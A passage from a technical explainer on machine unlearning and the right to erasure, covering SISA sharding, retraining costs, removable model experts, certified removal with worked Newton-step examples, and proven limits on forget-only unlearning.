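which for ten slices is 70%, or 7% of the total. However thin the slices, they save no more than a third on average, so most of the benefit comes from the shards.

The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate. On the same assumptions, handling ten requests one after another would repeat about 70% of the original training. Handling them as one batch would repeat about 50%, because some of them fall in the same shard, but the first person to ask would have to wait until the tenth request arrived. A batch of thirty would repeat about 84%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage over full retraining disappears at roughly three requests per shard.

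SISA doesn't reduce the amount of personal data the company holds. The next erasure request could fall in any shard, so the company has to keep all the remaining records, an index of which shard and slice each one is in, and a hundred checkpoints. A variant also requires the company to know who is likely to request erasure, so that it can put those people together in a few small shards and retrain the others less often. In a simulation with three countries whose residents request erasure at different rates, this reduced the expected retraining, while accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. But Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people by how likely they are to request erasure could make the model less fair.

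### Checkpoints that still carry the data

The company has to delete the four checkpoints of shard 4 from stages 7 to 10, because it trained them on the woman's record. The stage 10 checkpoint is the model that answered queries until she left. The company can keep the other 96 checkpoints, including the first six from shard 4.

Ordinary training offers no such clear line. A developer usually goes through the data in random order, often several times, and saves checkpoints periodically. Only checkpoints saved before the first use of the woman's record are free of it, and the developer can't identify them without a log of the order. Backup copies, versions customers have downloaded and models the company fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) from the old one also carry her data. Some systems never stop training. Grasshoff and colleagues describe these as a branching graph of models,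 each built on its predecessors, in which a request against one model affects every model that came after it.

An old version of a model also makes the retrained one less private. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack in which an outsider compares the model's answers before and after retraining to infer whether a particular record was the one removed. The attack worked less well against SISA with five shards, probably because averaging five models dilutes each record's effect. Deleting the old version prevents this comparison by anyone who hasn't already saved its answers.

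Checkpoints can also make exact deletion possible in larger models. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that logs a training run and deletes records by replaying the run without them from an earlier checkpoint. The log is small compared with a checkpoint, but the system also needs the checkpoints, and the paper gives no figure for the total storage. In one test on a language model, scores on 400 questions about the deleted material were almost the same before and after the deletion. The paper draws no conclusion about forgetting from this, because the test lacked a properly matched retrained model and scores from before the model first learned the material.

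### What SISA cost in accuracy

Bourtoule and colleagues measured SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices against retraining on everything. The more complex the task, the worse it did:

| Task | Erasure requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers, 10 classes) | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 points |
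| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

ImageNet has only about 1,300 pictures per class, so each of the 20 models had about 65 per class to learn from. The ImageNet accuracy is how often the right label was among the model's first five guesses.

The team recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting from a model already trained on ImageNet and applying SISA only to further training on CIFAR-100. With ten shards, the accuracy gap fell to about 4 points for the model's first guess and less than 1 point for its top five. Companies build models in a similar way today, but SISA then protects only the people in the second dataset. Removing a picture from the first would mean retraining the starting model and everything built on it.

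Later studies found further limits. In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022), a version of SISA for language tasks lost accuracy when data was scarce, apparently because each model went over its few examples too many times. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) found that the guarantee holds only if people decide to leave without regard to the published model, so it doesn't cover someone who asks for erasure because the model has just revealed her diagnosis. Drawing the shards independently of one another restores a guarantee for such requests. Researchers have since improved the division into shards and reduced the computation needed to retrain each model, but *SoK* (2026), a survey, concludes that the basic trade-off remains. More shards reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but leave the company with more models to train and store.

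### The price of a full run

Retraining a small model is affordable. Shi and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 512 Nvidia H100 chips in three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. At the same price per chip-hour, training the smaller model would cost about $73,000.

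Training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. On that trend, training a leading model a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion. Rerunning the training is still much cheaper than developing the model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs for released models. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research that the company wouldn't have to repeat.

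The largest developers could pay for an occasional rerun. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A $1.7 billion rerun every month would take up about half of that quarterly spending. Time is a harder limit, since Stanford HAI reports that training a leading model can take more than 100 days. Even a company that began retraining the day a request arrived could miss the GDPR's extended deadline of three months.

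Retraining the largest models is so expensive that researchers also lack a retrained model to test unlearning methods against. *GRIP* (2026), a study of unlearning in large language models, calls the retrained model "unattainable for any scalable method" at that size.

These figures are for an extra training run done only to erase data. A developer that is about to train a successor anyway can leave out the data of everyone who has requested erasure at almost no additional cost, provided it can find their records. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining of this kind. The person must then wait until the developer trains the next model and withdraws the old one.

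### Models with removable parts

A developer can avoid the extra run by confining each contributor's data to a removable part of the model. FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model, does this for organisations that own data. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of several parallel sub-networks, called experts. Each data owner receives a model trained on public data, adds an expert, and trains only that expert and its router entry on its own data. The owner then gives the developer the weights but not the data. If the owner later withdraws, the developer deletes the expert and its router entry, which requires neither the forget set nor the retain set.

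Shi and colleagues compared a four-expert version of FlexOlmo with a conventional model trained on all the data together. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, against 36.9 for the public model alone. The conventional model averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with the same amount of data, so separation lowered the average by 3.7 points when the amount of data was equal. In a larger version, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks. The team also tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents from the model and recovered 0.7% of them with the mathematics expert in place. The public model, which had never been trained on those documents, produced 0.1%, apparently because some openings allow only one continuation.

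The guarantee covers the removal of a whole data owner. If one patient of a hospital asks for erasure, the hospital has to retrain its expert on the other patients' records, so it must have kept them. An optional last step also makes the separation between owners less complete. The developer can tune the whole router on public texts that resemble each owner's private data, which raised the average from 51.3 to 52.4 in the larger version. The private data guides the choice of those texts, so it may slightly influence router entries that remain after its owner has left.

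Removal is harder after post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a useful assistant. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that FlexOlmo's practice of freezing the shared layers does not work at this stage. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on one measure when those layers were frozen and 46.4 when they were not. The developers therefore trained the shared layers too and averaged them across experts. Removing an expert afterwards leaves its owner's contribution in the averaged layers.

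*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to hazardous knowledge, moving that knowledge into experts that the developer removes before public release. On the base model, removal alone did not match the strongest conventional methods, and the team then added a light round of ordinary unlearning.

Other designs work at the level of individual people or documents. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) stores what a system learns while adapting to a user in a separate file, which can be deleted to erase that information. If the underlying model was trained on web pages about the user, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

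Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made the finest division so far in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article uses 100 of these sinks, determined by its title. Facts found in only one article tend to end up in its sinks, because few other articles disturb them there, while facts that recur across articles end up in the shared neurons. To unlearn an article, the developer stops using its combination of sinks, which requires the title but no training data.

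Switching off an article's sinks made the model lose the facts unique to that article but keep those that also appeared in others, closely matching a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. After the team removed the Harry Potter books from a second model, it relearned the text from extracts no faster than a model that had never been trained on the books learned it, whereas ten training steps undid a conventional unlearning method. General ability didn't suffer, with an average of 0.560 on four benchmarks against 0.555 for a standard model.

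Switching off the sinks leaves their weights in the file, however, so anyone who has the file and the title can switch them on again. In that respect the method resembles an output filter. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer can instead set the sinks to zero permanently, but they tested only the reversible switch. Permanently removing one article's sinks would also remove neurons that other articles use, because each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Erasing 80 articles chosen at random would zero about 63% of the pool.

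If five articles mention the same detail of a woman's life, the model may store it in the shared neurons, so switching off the neurons specific to those articles would not remove it. The developer also has to decide before training what counts as a source. If the model is divided by article, the developer can't readily remove a person's details that are scattered across many articles, and Ghosal and colleagues leave such requests as an open problem. They have not tried the design on models much larger than 1 billion weights or worked out how to preserve the separation through post-training.

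## Certified removal and the information it consumes

A company whose model has no removable parts can still try to correct the finished weights, much as it could correct an average age after removing one person. Certified removal is a correction that comes with a proof. The proof compares training on everyone's records and then unlearning one woman's with training without her records from the start. If both procedures produce nearly the same models with nearly the same probabilities, someone who examines the released model can learn little about whether the company ever trained on her records.

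### What ε and δ mean for the person who leaves

The proof uses the tolerances ε and δ to limit how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two histories. If δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely under one history as under the other. Suppose a retrained model has a 10% chance of putting the woman's risk of diabetes above 80%. The unlearned model's chance of doing so must then be between 9.0% and 11.1% if ε is 0.1, or between 3.7% and 27.2% if ε is 1.

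The value of ε also limits what an outsider can infer. Someone who first thinks the two histories are equally likely can become at most 52.5% sure of the right one when ε is 0.1, 73% sure when it is 1, and 99.3% sure when it is 5.

The other tolerance, δ, allows for rare exceptions. Without it, anything a retrained model could never do must also be impossible for the unlearned one. With δ at 0.00001, such an event may happen once in 100,000 times, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad it is, so it could expose her whole record.

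Many proofs compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure, including any random noise the procedure adds. A company could therefore satisfy this definition of removal perfectly by replacing every weight with a random number, which would make the model useless. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, point out that enough noise can certify essentially any method, so they measure accuracy separately. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) likewise sets separate requirements for removal and for how well the model still fits the remaining data.

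### Training so that no deletion step is needed

The definition comes from differential privacy, an older guarantee about training. Differentially private training limits how much any single record can change the model, usually by capping the size of each record's gradient and adding noise. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained this way already counts as a certified unlearned model. The company can delete the woman's row on the day she asks and leave the weights alone, without needing her record or anyone else's to carry out the removal.

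The company has to choose this before training, though, and the guarantee weakens as more people have their data removed. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) describes the standard argument, called group privacy, that a model private enough for changes of m records also satisfies an unlearning guarantee for m records. A model with ε = 0.1 for one person has ε = 1 for ten people and ε = 10 for a hundred, and δ grows even faster. To cover a hundred removals at ε = 1, the company would have to train at ε = 0.01, with far more noise.

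Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, compared differential privacy with retraining on image classifiers that used features learned from public photographs. On CIFAR-100, they trained a differentially private model further on the retain set for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Its accuracy never exceeded 20%, while retraining reached 60% in 34 epochs. This was true even at ε = 50, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ and so gives almost no protection. On the easier CIFAR-10, the private model reached 85%, but took nearly twice as long as Koloskova and colleagues' own method.

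### The Newton step

If a company trained without this protection, it has to change the weights when someone asks for their data to be removed. For simple models, the usual correction is a single Newton step. Guo and colleagues introduced this method for linear models in 2020, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

Training ends where the total gradient is zero. At that point, the gradient of the removed record and the gradient of everything else cancel out:

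gradient of the rest = −gradient of the removed record

The retrained weight is the one at which the gradient of the rest is itself zero. To find it, the company needs to know how fast that gradient changes as the weight moves, which is the curvature of the loss. If the gradient of the rest is 7.2 and it falls by 6 for every unit the weight moves down, the weight has to move down by 7.2/6 = 1.2. In general,

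new weight = old weight + gradient of the removed record / curvature of the rest.

Ridge regression, which fits a line and penalises large weights, gives a case small enough to check by hand. The model predicts y as w × x from three points, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 10). The loss on each point is ½(wx − y)², and the penalty is w²/2 in total. The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x² plus one:

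(2 + 6 + 30) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 1) = 38/15 = 2.533

Now the third point leaves. Its gradient is x(wx − y) = 3 × (7.6 − 10) = −7.2. The curvature of the rest is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, where the last 1 comes from the penalty. The Newton step gives

2.533 + (−7.2)/6 = 2.533 − 1.2 = 1.333.

Retraining on the two remaining points gives (2 + 6)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 8/6, which is also 1.333. The match is exact because a squared loss has the same curvature at every weight.

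In a model with many weights, the curvatures form a table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each weight. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical methods avoid building the full table and approximate the result of dividing by it.

### Which records the step reads

There are three ways to calculate the same step of −1.2, and they require different data:

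| What the company uses | Points it reads at deletion | Points it could already have destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the removed point and curvature of the rest | All three | None |
| Gradient and curvature of the rest | (1, 2) and (2, 3) | (3, 10) |
| Gradient of the removed point and a stored total curvature of 15 | (3, 10) | (1, 2) and (2, 3) |

In the third version, the company subtracts the removed point's curvature, 9, from the stored total to get 6. This requires the removed point but not the retain set.

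The second version matters more for a person who wants her data gone, because the company can destroy her record first and calculate the step from everyone else's. Zhang and colleagues prefer the gradient of the removed records because there are usually far fewer of them, and they estimate the curvature from a sample of the rest. This shortcut works only when training has reached its exact minimum, where the two gradients cancel. After the first deletion, the weights are only approximately right, so for later requests they calculate the gradient on the retain set anyway. A company that has the retain set can therefore claim only that her record reduces the computation for a Newton step, not that the step requires it. That weakens the case for keeping her record, even with the simple models where certificates work best.

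After the removal step, the company also has to destroy the old model, the old curvature totals and any saved copy of the deleted point's gradient. In the ridge example, someone with the old and new weights and curvature totals can recover the point. The totals differ by 15 − 6 = 9, which is x². Multiplying each weight by its total gives 38 and 8, and their difference, 30, is xy. So x is 3 and y is 10, or x is −3 and y is −10.

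### The error in logistic regression

Logistic regression sorts records into two classes, and the curvature of its loss changes with the weights. Suppose the points x = 1 and x = 2 are in the positive class and x = 3 is in the negative class, with the same penalty, w²/2. The gradients of the three points cancel at w = 0, so the trained weight is 0. To remove the third point, the Newton step divides that point's gradient, 1.5, by the curvature for the remaining data, 2.25, which moves the weight to 0.667. Retraining gives 0.715. The step falls short because it assumes the curvature stays at 2.25, but the curvature drops to about 1.84 as the weight rises to 0.715.

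The error of 0.048 is a privacy problem because its size and direction depend on the removed record. The company can hide the error by adding random noise, but first it needs an upper limit on it. Retraining to find that limit would defeat the purpose, so the company can use the remaining gradient instead. At a weight of 0.667, the gradient on the two remaining points is −0.090. The penalty keeps the curvature at 1 or more everywhere, so the retrained weight is at most 0.090/1 = 0.090 from 0.667.

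Given a limit Δ on the error, Zhang and colleagues use normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of

(Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise is 4.84 times Δ. An error of 0.09 therefore requires noise of 0.44, more than half the size of the weight. A second Newton step brings the weight to 0.7143, compared with 0.7148 for retraining. A limit of 0.001 on the error is then enough, and the noise falls to 0.005. The company should fix the limit in advance, because someone could learn something about a record from a noise level chosen for it.

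Researchers have also tried to allocate the noise more carefully. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* varies the amount by direction, according to the curvature of the loss. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) fits the noise to the record being removed, so an ordinary record needs less than the worst case. For noisy training, the paper's full proof covers only ridge regression.

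### Repeated deletions

Each approximate step starts from the result of the last one, so the errors can add up. If the noise covers a total error of 0.01 and every deletion may add 0.001, the allowance runs out after ten deletions. The company then has to retrain the model, which it can do only if it has kept the retain set.

Publishing many versions of a model also weakens the guarantee, because each release carries fresh noise and someone who collects them can average some of it out. To certify T releases together, Shang and colleagues increase the noise in proportion to √T, so certifying a hundred releases takes ten times as much noise as certifying one.

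They also found that the errors don't have to build up if the company repeats the Newton step at each deletion. The number of steps depends on what the company may keep between requests:

| What the company may keep | Steps if each release has its own certificate | Steps if one certificate covers all releases |
|---|---|---|
| A private, noise-free model | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 | 3 |

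The noise-free model is auxiliary information that makes the next deletion easier. However, it still contains the small errors that the noise was added to hide, so stealing it would expose them. Under the stricter rule, the company discards that model and the random numbers it added, because anyone who had those numbers could subtract them from the published model. It keeps the published model and the retain set. The calculation never uses the record being removed, so the company can delete that record before starting.

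In one experiment, Shang and colleagues removed 300 of 1,200 records one at a time from a logistic regression with 300 weights. Over ten repetitions, 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed extra computation after the third step. Gradient descent took about 125 times as much arithmetic. The proofs require convex models, whose loss has a single valley, and assume that deletion requests don't depend on earlier releases. As with SISA, the proofs therefore don't cover a person who requests deletion because the model has just revealed something about her.

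Even a certificate for the whole series guarantees only that the releases reveal little more than a series of retrained models with the same noise would. It therefore doesn't rule out the before-and-after comparison that works against retrained models.

### Neural networks

The Newton derivation fails for neural networks because their curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. Dividing by it then produces an enormous step or one in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues repaired it in 2024 by adding a constant λ to the curvature and capping the overall size of the weights at C during training. Their basic limit on the error is

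Δ = 2C(M × C + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the curvature can change and λ_min is the lowest curvature.

On a CIFAR-10 network, raising λ from 10 to 10,000 lowered the limit from 390 to 44, but the measured distance from the retrained model stayed at 26.2. A large λ shrinks the Newton step almost to nothing, and the limit then approaches 2C, the greatest possible distance between two models whose size is at most C. The lower limit therefore comes from hardly changing the model and relying on the noise for removal.

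For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an error of 44 would require noise of about 212 on every weight, which would make the network useless. Yet in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the network scored 83.0 on test images both before and after unlearning, so its actual guarantee was presumably much weaker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set constants such as M by hand, because these are hard to calculate for a real network, and that this makes the certified level imprecise. On the images it was supposed to forget, the unlearned network scored 87.8, close to the original's 88.0, while the retrained network scored 82.7. The unlearned and original networks' scores on these images varied by several points between runs. The method was more than ten times as fast as retraining.

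Koloskova and colleagues dropped the Newton step altogether and certified a form of noisy fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. The company scales the weights down if their overall size exceeds a fixed limit.
2. It trains on the retain set for a set number of steps. At each step it caps the gradient, usually shrinks the weights a little, and adds noise.
3. It stops adding noise and trains normally on the retain set until accuracy recovers.

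The first step limits how far apart the two histories can be, and every noisy step makes them harder to tell apart. Ordinary training afterwards can't bring the woman's data back, because it uses only other people's records. The proof needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss. The method never reads the forget set, so the company can destroy her record on the day she asks, but it must keep everyone else's.

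The tests removed a random 10% of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, one version of the method took 10 epochs to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining took 18 and 30. These accuracies are low, and the network had only 20,000 weights. The advantage over retraining narrowed with more computation, and Koloskova and colleagues expect larger networks to be harder because the noise affects every weight.

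In one run, the settings halved every weight at each of 30 noisy steps, so the direct contribution of the original weights fell to about a billionth. Accuracy dropped almost to zero before recovering. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of further training.

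Dolgova and Stich explain why a procedure with this kind of certificate, if its length is fixed in advance, can't both ensure good accuracy and be much faster than the best way of retraining. The certificate's proof covers every possible starting model, including one with random weights. If the procedure quickly turned the original model into a good unlearned one, the guarantee means it would do nearly as well from random weights, which would make it a faster way of training from scratch.

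They avoid this argument by offering a weaker guarantee. Their certificate covers two models whose distance apart the company has estimated, rather than every starting model. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time, which does less damage at each step. When they removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the method took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. It scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for retraining.

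However, the estimate takes a long time to compute. Dolgova and Stich obtained it by training ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on the data and the other trained without it. At 46 minutes a run, that would take about 15 hours, so it saves time only if the company reuses the estimate for roughly twenty deletions or more. The estimate also holds only for similar deletions. If the company later finds it too optimistic, it can recalculate ε for the model it has already released, but the person who left will have had less protection than the company told her.

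*SoK* lists other ways to obtain a certificate for neural networks, such as updating only the most important weights or replacing the network's loss with a simpler approximation.

### Certificates without the retain set

Some companies have deleted their training data, or bought a model without receiving its training data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a certificate for this case in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*. The company estimates the curvature from surrogate data, meaning other records with similar statistics. It still needs the forget set to subtract the removed records' curvature from that estimate and to compute their gradient for the Newton step.

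In the ridge example, poorly matched surrogates lead to the wrong weight. Suppose the company has lost the original points and uses surrogates with x values of 1.5, 2 and 3. Their squares add up to 15.25 instead of 14. Adding the penalty and subtracting the removed point's 9 gives an estimated curvature of 7.25 instead of 6. The step becomes −7.2/7.25 = −0.99, and the weight ends at 1.54 instead of 1.333.

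The noise has to cover this extra error. Basaran and colleagues scale the noise to the total variation distance between the original and surrogate data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The proof assumes the company knows this distance, but a company can't measure it without the original data.

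They therefore estimate it from the model. The company trains a second model on the surrogate data and compares its predictions with the original model's. It also uses the original model to generate artificial inputs that resemble the original training data, and compares these inputs with the surrogate data. Basaran and colleagues accept that using an estimate may weaken the theorem's guarantee.

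They tested the method mainly on linear classifiers that used features from an existing network, removing 10% of the data. With the most skewed surrogate data, the results were close to retraining:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, surrogate method | Test accuracy, retrained | Accuracy on forgotten images, surrogate method | Accuracy on forgotten images, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
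| Stanford Dogs | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| Caltech256 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 74.6% | 72.2% |

A membership inference test on CIFAR-10 was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the retrained model and 50% for random guessing. Such results show the method does little harm to accuracy, but they can't confirm the certified ε, which depends on the estimated distance and on other constants that the team tuned by hand.

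The method suits a company that has deleted its whole dataset, provided that the person requesting removal can lend it a copy of their records used in training. If no copy exists, the method can't run. Surrogate data can also be personal data, in which case the people it describes bear a dataset risk so that someone else's data can be removed from the model.

### What a certificate proves and what it assumes

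A certificate is a theorem about a procedure, so it covers the woman's case only if the company followed that procedure and identified all of her records beforehand. Like retraining, it doesn't cover other people's records that mention her, old versions of the model, or a copy of her data that the company forgot to delete.

The constants deserve as much scrutiny as the proof, because the noise will be too small if the true curvature changes faster than the company assumed or the surrogate data is a worse match than it estimated. The model will still work normally, so nothing will alert the company to the mistake. For a linear model with a known penalty, an auditor can check the limit if the retain set still exists, using the gradient that remains, as in the logistic example. For deep networks, *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* says the main obstacle to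 certificates tailored to individual records is limiting one record's effect through training.

A certified guarantee can be strong or weak. At ε = 0.1, a person whose data is removed has real protection, and at ε = 50 she has practically none, though both satisfy the definition. A company that offers a certificate to a customer, or to a supervisory authority (which may not accept it), should state ε, δ, the number of deletions covered, how it obtained each constant and which records it kept to run the procedure. All of these methods except differentially private training need the retain set, the forget set or both during deletion. For some learning tasks, researchers have proved that an organisation has to store something.

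## Proven limits on forgetting with little or no stored data

A company that deletes its training data early may later be unable to remove anyone's data from its model. In October 2026, Radić and colleagues proved this for forget-only unlearning, where the company has only the trained model and the records to be removed. With some learning methods, many different datasets produce the same model, and the right result of a deletion depends on which one the company used. No algorithm can determine which one it was from the model and those records alone, however much computing power it has.

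### Two datasets with the same model

The simplest example is a threshold learner, which sorts numbers into two classes. It uses the smallest training example in the positive class as its cut-off and counts every number from there upwards as positive. Suppose a clinic applies it to a blood test, and the patients with the disease scored 3, 5 and 9. The model is the number 3. If the patients with the disease at another clinic scored 3, 8 and 9, that clinic's model is also 3.

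At both clinics, the patient who scored 3 asks for erasure. Retraining would give 5 at the first clinic and 8 at the second. A forget-only method receives the same model (3) and the same record (3) at both, so it must give the same answer or the same random mix of answers. Returning 5 is wrong at the second clinic, returning 6.5 is wrong at both, and choosing between 5 and 8 by coin toss is wrong half the time.

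Either clinic could find the right answer if it had kept its other positive scores. Keeping the 3 doesn't help, because the method already had it. The method lacks information about the people who stayed, so the proof gives a company no reason to keep the record of the person who is leaving. Keeping only the forget set looks like the most defensible form of retention under the GDPR, but a company that does so may be keeping it for a method that can't work.

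### The general bound

Radić and colleagues extend the example to k datasets that all contain the forget set and produce the same model, but retraining without the forget set gives models that are far apart. They measure closeness to retraining with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. As α grows, this measure approaches the ε guarantee of certified removal with δ set to zero. They also require the method to roughly preserve a model when the forget set is empty, which rules out methods that always return the same useless model.

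For very large α, the proof runs as follows:

1. Draw a region around each of the k retrained models, small enough that no two regions overlap.
2. Run the method on a retrained model with nothing to delete. Its output misses that model's region with a probability of at most u.
3. Run the method on the original model and the forget set. These inputs are the same for all k datasets, so there is only one distribution of outputs.
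4. Because the regions don't overlap, at least one of them gets no more than 1/k of that distribution. The unlearned model misses this region with a probability of at least (k − 1)/k, while the retrained model misses it with a probability of at most u.

The guarantee allows these probabilities to differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so

ε ≥ log((k − 1)/k) − log u.

A similar argument about hitting the regions gives ε ≥ log k + log(1 − u), which is stronger when k is large. For smaller α, the terms log((k − 1)/k) and log(1 − u) are divided by (α − 1)/α.

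For the two clinics, k is 2. If u is 1%, e^ε must be at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9. An outsider who starts out undecided between the two histories could then become 98% sure of the right one. With 1,000 such datasets and u at 10%, ε is at least 6.8.

The result is worse for the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the record to be removed is the positive point (0.1, 0). One dataset also contains the positive point (0.1, 0.1) and the negative point (−0.1, −0.1). The other contains the positive point (0.1, −0.1) and the negative point (−0.1, 0.1). With the record included, both datasets give the weights (10, 0). After the deletion, the correct weights are (5, 5) for the first dataset and (5, −5) for the second, which are 10 apart.

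Moving all the points ten times closer to zero makes the distance 100, and moving them even closer can increase it without limit. A fixed amount of noise therefore can't hide the difference, and no finite ε holds for every dataset, even if only one person leaves. Rescaling the weights to length 1 would limit the distance to about 1.4, but the two correct boundaries would still be at right angles.

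Radić and colleagues also prove that such collisions exist for any method that minimises the number of training mistakes, provided a limited number of examples can single out each possible rule. They combine a few records that favour one rule with many more that favour another, then delete the larger group. Unlike an ordinary erasure request, this forget set makes up most of the dataset.

### How much a model would have to remember

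Forget-only unlearning can still succeed if the model carries enough information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculated a minimum for the threshold learner but did not show that it is enough. With n records spread over N possible values, the ordinary model carries about log(N/n) bits of information about the dataset. To support any deletion of up to m records, where m is at most half of n, a model must carry at least on the order of m log(N/n) bits.

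The first clinic shows why the requirement grows with m. If the patient who scored 3 leaves, the answer is 5, and if the patient who scored 5 also leaves, the answer is 9. The clinic doesn't know which request will come, so its model has to contain both answers. The proof divides the possible values into n ranges and places one record at random in each. It then lists m possible requests, each of which exposes a different record as the new cut-off.

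Suppose there are 1,000 records and 1,024,000 possible values, so each range contains 1,024 values. The ordinary model carries 10 bits. A model that can exactly handle any request for up to 100 deletions must carry at least 1,000 bits. For 500 deletions, the minimum is 5,000 bits, half the information in the dataset. The proven minimum is somewhat lower for approximate unlearning.

A single cut-off can't hold all this information, so the clinic would need a different kind of model or a separate data store. Putting the information in the model would also give an attacker more to extract.

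Sometimes the missing information is only a count. In one of the constructions for ridge regression, every record belongs to a category and has the label +1 or −1, and each category contains equal numbers of both. All the weights are zero, however many records there are. If a +1 record is deleted and the penalty is 1, the correct new weight is −1/2 for a category that had one pair of records, −1/4 for two pairs and −1/6 for three. The original model doesn't contain enough information to determine which is right, but a stored count for each category would be enough. These counts are the curvature totals that a Newton step uses, and they reveal much less about people than the full records.

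Other bounds apply even if the company is allowed to store auxiliary information. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) considers rules that pick out a single value, and datasets that contain each value once or twice. Deleting one copy can change the correct rule only if no other copy remains. The company must therefore record which values had duplicates, and the storage this requires grows in proportion to the number of possible values. According to *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025), Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in 2025 that exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires storing the entire dataset.

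### What this means for data minimisation and large models

A company that used one of these learners and then deleted all its training data, in line with the storage limitation principle, may be unable to honour a later erasure request that covers the model. Deleting the data lowers the risk of a breach for everyone, but it can leave one person's influence in the model permanently. The company can avoid this conflict by training with differential privacy or by keeping a small summary of the data that is enough to carry out erasure for its type of model, but it has to decide to do so before it deletes the data.

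The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, so they don't show that forget-only unlearning must fail on large neural networks. Many individual requests are easy. For example, if the patient who scored 9 leaves, the right answer at both clinics is still 3. A network with billions of weights may also have memorised enough to identify the right result. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that memorisation, and they haven't calculated their bounds for modern architectures. The bounds also don't cover weaker aims, such as stopping a chatbot from repeating a passage.

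*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies a setting closer to how developers train language models, in stages on different data. The order of the stages affects how the finished model responds to unlearning. A method that uses only gradients on the forget set, without information about the order of the stages, can't in general match retraining. The developer could use the retain set instead, but would typically need more of it as the training data becomes more complex.

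*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that an unlearning method guaranteed to work for every training algorithm can do no better than retraining, because it makes no real use of the original model. A company that buys a finished model therefore needs to know how the seller trained it before relying on a certificate.

### Definitions that cover everything a company stores

If unlearning requires stored information, that information may preserve the record the company was supposed to erase. The usual definition doesn't rule this out, because it compares only models. In the example of the five ages, the company could publish the correct new mean, 35, and keep the old total, 200, on a private server. Several researchers have therefore proposed definitions that also cover what the company stores.

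Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan set the strictest standard in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. They compare the real world, where a woman gives the company her data and later has it deleted, with an imaginary world where she never contacted the company. The company's memory, together with everything other people have received from it, must have almost the same distribution in both worlds. Keeping the total of 200 fails this test because the total would have been 140 without the 60-year-old. An empty gap in a file can also fail if its size shows how long the deleted record was.

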